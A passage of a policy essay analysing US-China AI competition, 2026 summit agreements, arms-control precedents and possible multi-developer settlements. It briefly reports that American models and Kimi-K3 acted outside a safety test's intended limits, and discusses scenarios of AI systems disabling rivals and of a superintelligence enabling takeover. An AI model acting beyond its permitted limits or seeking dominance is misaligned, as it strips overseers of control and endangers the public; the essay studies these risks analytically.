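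If catastrophe looks severe enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it looks somewhat less severe, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does too. If catastrophe worries them little compared with coming second, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Sometimes the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind gambles on overtaking it. If the winner doesn't take everything, the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing attractive. Pausing also makes sense in more cases when neither state is sure what superintelligence requires, because neither can count on winning a race.

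It isn't clear which case fits the United States and China. China's shortage of compute suggests the lopsided case, but its models are only months behind, which suggests a more even race. Chip controls that widened the gap could make it easier for Washington to pause and give Beijing more reason to gamble.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, including a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Polls of Americans provide little evidence of what Xi Jinping believes. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban.

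None of these arguments treats the race as a game of chicken, but it could become one if two racers were much more dangerous than one. Suppose a lone racer could take its time and face a 5 percent risk of disaster, while two racers would cut corners and face a 20 percent risk. With W at 1 and D at 9, racing alone is worth 0.5 to a government, a joint pause 0, pausing alone −1.4 and a joint race −1.8. Each government would then rather let the other race alone than race against it, but it would try hard to convince the other that it would race anyway.

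President Trump's public statements fit a prisoner's dilemma. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes his post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and reports his view that his leadership and regulatory authority were sufficient protection. These statements treat victory as very valuable and the risk of disaster as small. But someone playing chicken would say the same things, so they don't establish what he believes.

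### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI.

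On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

Each government then published its own account, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both. The American government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government wrote that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". Saying that talks can continue commits China to less than setting a date would.

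The channel can be compared to the 1963 hotline, but the hotline agreement specified who would maintain the line and deliver the messages. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the new channel or what each side would have to disclose. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that for now the channel amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, without a standing technical staff.

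Both countries would have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund mentions that both American models and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 have acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. But a government can report only what it knows. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident only after the company had told Washington.

Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they limit neither side and include no verification or enforcement. The hotline set no limits either, and the first caps on missile launchers came nine years later. The two governments may have less time than that to agree on limits for AI.

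Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

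Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human being involved. A rule covering any military decision would apply to a drone choosing its own target, while a rule about starting major operations might require only that an officer order an attack by a thousand such drones.

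China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. It says Xi called for human control of AI, but not that the two leaders agreed on it. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement on military AI would work.

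An earlier, narrower agreement is better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and the Chinese government echoed it in its own summary, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But if a Chinese commander now delegated a major operation to an AI, Washington could cite little beyond Bessent's description of a private conversation.

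Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which probably helps explain why the leaders could reach it. Neither country falls behind in the AI race by keeping a person in charge of major operations, and neither wants a machine to start a war between them. The rule could become a military disadvantage if automated forces came to fight so quickly that waiting for a person meant losing.

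The two sides made no such progress where they compete directly. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open afterwards (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed only on things that two governments might accept in any of the three games, so the talks are weak evidence that either would give up an advantage.

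### An agreement abroad and compliance at home

A leader who makes a deal with a rival also has to get people at home to accept it and carry it out. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. Each government has a range of agreements that would be accepted at home, and a deal is possible only where the two ranges overlap. A government may sign in good faith and then break the agreement because it can't get the support at home to carry it out, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

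Cold War governments faced this problem too. Many American senators disliked the higher Soviet ceilings in SALT I, and in 1972 Congress passed an amendment by Henry Jackson calling for equal limits in any later treaty. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it.

Weapons makers also lobbied. Soviet missiles were designed by state bureaus that competed for projects. In the late 1960s Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, who headed two of these bureaus, each pressed for his own new missile, and the leadership eventually deployed both. American contractors answered to shareholders and had allies in Congress.

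But the bureaus and the contractors each had essentially one customer, the government that signed the treaties. General Dynamics built the American ground-launched cruise missile and Martin Marietta the Pershing II. When the INF Treaty banned both weapons, the government stopped buying them. The companies couldn't sell them commercially, and they had plenty of other military work. The government could even offer a private company's premises for inspection. Soviet inspectors spent years outside a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a rocket motor manufacturer.

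AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public. A limit on new models would therefore threaten most of a developer's income, and cancelling its government contracts would not be enough to make it comply. The Pentagon has already tried excluding Anthropic, which stayed at the frontier. Customers would also have reason to object. Scrapping the Pershing II missile took away nothing that civilians used, but millions of people would notice if their AI tools stopped improving while foreign ones got better.

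The number of companies also makes involuntary defection more likely. If each of five American developers had an independent 95 percent chance of complying with a limit, the chance that all five complied would be 77 percent. If the deal also had to bind a dozen equally reliable Chinese developers, the chance that all 17 complied would fall to 42 percent. A deal between two governments would therefore still depend on many companies' separate decisions. If one American company breached the limit, Beijing would have to work out whether the company or Washington was responsible.

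In the United States, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business favour a slower pace and the president rejects one, which partly reverses the usual roles. The executives' support should make compliance easier to secure than if the industry opposed any limit. However, Roytburg notes that the industry is not united and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg differs from the other chief executives. Those who support a slowdown in principle might also fight a particular limit that favoured a competitor.

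A deal between the governments would solve two problems that the companies can't solve alone. It would bring in the Chinese developers, and a limit set by law would mean American companies didn't have to agree on one among themselves and risk antitrust suits. The Trump administration already reviews new models before release. The German Marshall Fund calls this review strict but only nominally voluntary, and notes that no formal AI legislation backs it. Informal pressure may work on companies that want the government's goodwill, but it would be a poor basis for a promise to China, because a later president could drop it and a company could challenge it in court.

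Xi can probably make companies obey more easily than an American president can. Chinese developers are much less likely to sue their government. But he probably has a harder time proving that they obey. Beijing can see from American lawsuits and public quarrels what Washington can and can't make its companies do, while Washington sees far less of what goes on between Chinese officials and Chinese companies.

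### Countries outside the deal

According to Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China together have more AI compute than China. If they pooled it, they might be able to do what China has done. They are unlikely to pool it because they include allies and enemies of both powers, and none has a developer near the frontier. Roussel and colleagues accept that the world has more than two AI powers, but they model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated.

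Suppose the United States and China banned training above a certain size, and one country outside the agreement had a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the same capability. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, that country would get there in about three years. At sixtyfold a year, the top of Barnett's range, it would take ten months. In practice, the ban would probably slow the improvement in methods, because American and Chinese developers do much of the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

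A company could also evade an agreement by moving a forbidden project to a data centre in a third country. Chinese developers have already moved projects abroad to use chips they couldn't import. The two governments would therefore have to control what their companies did abroad, and would need help from the countries that host the data centres.

Some of those countries might refuse. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI more widely. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. China would find it awkward to promise these countries access and then agree with the United States to restrict open-weight models. Its partners therefore limit the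 deals it can accept, much as companies and senators limit those an American president can accept.

The damage an outsider could do to a bilateral deal depends on how much power the winner of the race would gain. British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons did not undermine SALT I, because a small arsenal couldn't give its owner control of the world. If the first superintelligence could, one small country that kept developing AI would be enough to undo the deal. If being first brought only a moderate advantage, the United States and China could tolerate a country that was behind them and resume work if it got too close. The belief that the winner takes everything therefore makes a bilateral deal harder to reach and easier for others to undo.

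The United States and China would have considerable leverage over everyone else if they acted together. The United States can restrict the chips that other countries need, and China can decide whether its developers keep publishing models. Yang reports that Chinese models handled a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter by September, and about two-thirds of it in developing countries. Without new American chips or new Chinese models, most outsiders would fall further behind. At present, each power has a reason to keep supplying them, because when a country builds on one power's technology, the other loses a customer.

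Even together, two governments could do little about the models people have already downloaded. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states and are controlled through chains of command, as Yang says, but most AI risk is not confined to a few states or controlled in this way. A bilateral pause might keep the next generation of models away from criminals in a third country, but they could keep using the current one.

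## Forms a settlement among many developers could take

A settlement is a lasting arrangement, formal or tacit, that its members prefer to keep. A settlement on AI could take roughly four forms. Projects could merge until only one or a few remain. The United States and China could agree with each other and impose terms on everyone else. Many states could sign a treaty as equals. Or developers and governments could keep one another in check for a long time without a central agreement.

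### Merging projects until few or one remain

Merging is attractive mainly because companies with one owner have no reason to race each other. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to reach AGI first, because he expected the winner to dominate everyone else militarily. A national merger would need the consent of a few American companies, or a law forcing them to merge, but it would not need China's agreement.

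In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual reasons for such a race and argue that they are also reasons to avoid it. Racing makes sense only if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. Such an advantage would have to include the ability to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, hoping that the war would stay limited.

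Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the United States could avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

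If China can steal the project's results, it keeps up and the project achieves little. Security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack, and would probably also put the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

This argument works well against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker if Fearon is right that a nuclear power could still retaliate, though the United States would then have less to gain by rushing. Much of the danger comes from approaching superintelligence, which separate companies could also do. A national project would add an open declaration of intent and a single large target.

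A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would have governments work together on one project. China would have little reason to attack a project it had joined. But every government with a capable developer would have to share control, and each might suspect the others of copying the results for secret work at home. The members would also have to stop anyone else from starting a rival project, so they would still need an agreement with outsiders or a way to coerce them.

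### Two states managing everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) shows how two rivals can manage other countries. As *The Nuclear Club* explains, it recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to work towards eliminating their own arsenals.

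The superpowers cooperated closely on this even as they aimed missiles at each other. They shared sensitive intelligence and met regularly, according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, and states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

A single treaty was not enough for every country. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models each state as having a local rival. A state joins the treaty if the reward for joining (a) plus the punishment for staying out (d) is at least the value of having nuclear weapons when its rival has none (z) minus the cost of building them (c), or a + d ≥ z − c.

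Suppose three countries need incentives worth 1, 2 and 9 to join a treaty. A treaty with the same terms for all of them would have to give each one 9, for a total of 27. An alternative is to offer everyone 1, make a side deal worth another 1 with the second country, and leave the third out. That would take incentives worth 3, plus the resources needed to punish the third country if the superpowers choose to.

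Actual membership roughly followed this pattern. Mexico and Senegal joined quickly because they had little use for nuclear weapons. South Korea needed a side deal. When it planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later left.

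In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to work together to coerce reluctant states, and that this was practical only because most states complied voluntarily. In a review published by ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they pay too little attention to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. If he is right, the superpowers needed a specific shared worry as well as a general interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons.

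A settlement on AI would need the consent of Washington and Beijing first. Barnett thinks an agreement between them could plausibly be the core of a wider one if each brought in its allies. In his plan, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Countries could keep running existing models, so most would give up fairly little by joining.

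Control over supplies could sustain the arrangement, as it did in the nuclear case. The superpowers had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, which let them demand that customers outside the treaty accept the same inspections as members. Barnett wants governments to steer small buyers towards renting computing power remotely instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that are easy to track. Renting would also let a supplier cut off a customer who broke the rules.

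The NPT also let the superpowers keep their own weapons. If a single superintelligence could be disastrous, the United States and China would have to accept the limits of an AI agreement themselves. That would make the agreement fairer to others but much less attractive to the two countries managing it.

Arrangements like this can fail because those excluded resent them or because those managing them quarrel. In May 2026 the 191 parties to the NPT ended their review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the conference's chairman blamed much of the failure on a clause about Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

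The treaty remains in force despite these failures, but the cooperation behind it is weakening, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, similarly warns that the conditions that let the superpowers restrain competition among nuclear suppliers may be eroding. Competition between the United States and China for AI customers would weaken an AI version of the treaty in the same way.

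### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a deal between two governments would leave out too many important actors, including AI companies. They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and developers that would set rules for itself and stricter ones for everyone else.

The cartel's members would make military AI easier to recognise. They could require it to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware, or make decisions that people can trace. They would not try to limit AI in general, which Vaynman and Volpe think is hopeless because military and civilian AI look almost the same, and inspectors who examined either closely enough to tell them apart would learn a country's military and commercial secrets.

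Policy can make similar technologies easier to tell apart, as it did with long-range missiles and space rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish by satellite.

Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The threat of exclusion may be weaker for AI companies, since Anthropic stayed at the frontier after the Pentagon moved to exclude it. The cartel would probably need to control access to civilian markets as well as military ones.

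The cartel's bigger weakness is that it depends on AI progress being fairly even. Vaynman and Volpe accept that nobody would join if a cheat could secretly gain a large or lasting advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider a case in which the first superintelligence is decisive. The cartel could therefore make ordinary military competition safer, but it offers little protection against a sudden breakthrough.

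### A treaty among equals

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five powers. Its stated aims included reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", in the words of the *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). EBSCO gives these ceilings:

| Country | Total tonnage allowed |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
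| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The first three ceilings are in the ratio 5:5:3. The U.S. Navy gives rounder figures of 500,000 and 300,000 tons, in the same ratio, and notes that most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships. Every member had to consent, even though the treaty allowed them fleets of different sizes.

No navy could match the others combined. The United States had 525,000 tons, while Britain and Japan together had 840,000. American leaders could accept this partly because the same conference ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed to limit their bases in the western Pacific, where Japan most feared them. The five powers could agree on fleet sizes once they had also dealt with alliances and geography. Three nuclear powers might need a similar bargain.

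The limits were also easy to check, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. But the treaty didn't cap the total tonnage of smaller warships, so the competition shifted to cruisers, much as the nuclear competition later shifted from missile launchers to warheads under SALT I. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. An AI treaty that limited only the largest training runs would similarly push developers towards more efficient training and other ways to improve their models.

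Japan came to see the ratio as unfair and demanded equality. Its delegates walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. The U.S. Naval Institute describes American and British leaders as fairly calm about this because they expected to win any naval race. They did outbuild Japan, but the race led into a war in the Pacific.

Katzke and Futerman are the most optimistic about a mainly self-enforcing treaty. In their example, each of two states values a joint pause at 10, racing alone at 2, a joint race at 1 and pausing alone at 0. If q is the chance that the other state pauses, pausing is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). A state should therefore pause if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

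The more members a treaty has, the more each must trust the others. If one racing state would spoil the pause for everyone, a member of a six-state treaty needs to be at least 64 percent confident that each of the other five will pause. With ten states, the threshold is 78 percent. These thresholds are still modest, but only because the example assumes a joint pause is so much better than any other outcome.

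Katzke and Futerman also think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies more to AI that armies and businesses already use. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, would make their treaty harder to verify.

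### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose each member of an agreement independently complies with probability 0.95. If the agreement needs all n members to comply, the chance that it holds is 0.95^n. The table compares this with two easier cases. In the first, the agreement can survive a single breach. In the second, the two strongest members detect and reverse 80 percent of breaches by the others, but nobody polices those two.

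| Members | Every member must comply | One breach is tolerable | The two strongest enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 6 | 74% | 97% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 83% |

Tolerating one breach makes a ten-member agreement about as reliable as a strict two-member agreement. Enforcement by two stronger members also helps, because it raises each weaker member's effective compliance from 95 to 99 percent. But it can't raise the agreement's overall reliability above 90 percent, since either enforcer might cheat.

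To last, a settlement has to survive many occasions on which a member could breach it. If each member has a 95 percent chance of complying in any given year, an agreement that ends at the first breach has a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years with two members and a 5 percent chance with six. If the six members could tolerate one breach each year and repair the damage before the next year began, the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would rise to 72 percent.

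The NPT could not have survived if it had depended on every party complying. If each of its 191 parties had an independent 95 percent chance of complying, about ten would be expected to cheat, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 18,000. In practice, far fewer have cheated, and the treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal.

The naval treaty could not survive Japan's defection, because Japan had 18 percent of the total tonnage allowed and the United States could not keep to its limits while Japan ignored its own. A breach is easier to tolerate if the cheater is weak, so it often matters who cheats, not how many do. An AI treaty might survive a small country's secret project if training took years and others could catch it in time, but not if a single success would be decisive.

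The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In a working paper on the nuclear regime, Kaplow (2014) argues that states look at an agreement's track record when deciding whether to comply, particularly if each is restraining itself in return for the others' restraint. Each member's choice to comply or cheat then makes the others more likely to do the same. In the extreme case, all members comply together 95 percent of the time and all cheat together the other 5 percent. A strict six-member agreement would then hold 95 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. But tolerating one breach would no longer help, because no member would ever cheat alone.

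### A balance without a central agreement

In a balance of power, each developer or government would stay strong enough to stop the others from dominating it. This needs nobody's consent, and it is what the world will have if nobody agrees to anything else. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium is close to this, though it includes a promise not to attack. MAIM would be a more threatening version that relies on the fear of sabotage.

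In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of whether a balance can last between powerful AI systems, rather than between the companies that build them. The first system needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second starts L later and needs time D to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if A is less than L + D.

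Suppose the leading AI system needs three months to prepare an attack, and a rival needs one month to prepare a defence once it catches up to the leader's current level. A rival one month behind would be ready in two months, before the attack, but one seven months behind would need eight. By this reasoning, the leading American companies could balance one another more easily than China, which is about seven months behind, could balance the United States.

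The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two never bargain. It also fits AI systems with their own goals better than it fits companies, which can go to court, or nuclear-armed states. But it shows the main way a balance would fail, which is one project improving too fast for the others to respond.

A balance can also remain stable while making every other settlement harder to reach. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. The five are more efficient training methods, new kinds of AI that need less compute, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Four others are reversible, including governments' refusal to accept inspections and their unwillingness to enforce limits.

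Governments can change their minds later, but they can't undo what developers have learned or published in the meantime. Barnett adds that spreading development to more countries would give negotiators more parties to satisfy, and that countries less clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing would be harder to bring into a deal. A few holdouts with little hardware might give way to economic pressure or threats of force. If holdouts had enough chips for a large training run, limits elsewhere might achieve very little.

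States that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began. Barnett doesn't know how much spread would be too much, and thinks governments may find out only afterwards. That uncertainty is a good reason to track chips now, though it doesn't show that a ban is already necessary.

### Fewer poles and concentrated power

Merging projects makes AI easier to control, but also makes it easier for people who want to misuse it to take control. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country. A company head, project leader or security official could use it to stage a coup. Courts and legislatures would then depend on the goodwill of a few people. A race would increase this risk, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

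Separate companies provide some protection. When the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic refused and took the dispute to court. The staff of a single government project could still refuse an order, but they would have no independent company to support them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powerful AI systems to one because having many makes it more likely that at least one shares human values. If each system had a 10 percent chance of sharing them, a single dominant system would be safe only 10 percent of the time, but there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten independent systems was on humanity's side. One friendly system might not be enough, and they accept that long wars between the others could still kill people. Systems built in similar ways may also share faults, which would make ten systems much less of a safeguard.

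As a rough calculation, suppose each project independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 23 percent with five projects, 10 percent with two, and 5 percent with one. Going from five projects to two removes 13 percentage points of risk. Merging the last two removes only 5 more, and it also removes the last rival that could resist a takeover. If a takeover would be as bad as a disaster, that final merger makes sense only if it raises the chance of a takeover by less than 5 percentage points.

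Two projects would therefore bring most of the benefit in this example, provided they were independent enough to check each other. If both belonged to the same government, they would be a weak safeguard against that government. If one belonged to the United States and the other to China, each could resist the other's bid for dominance, but neither could do much about a coup inside the other country. If all the projects would fail in the same way at the same level of capability, merging them would concentrate power without reducing the risk of an accident, unless ending the race made the remaining developers more careful.
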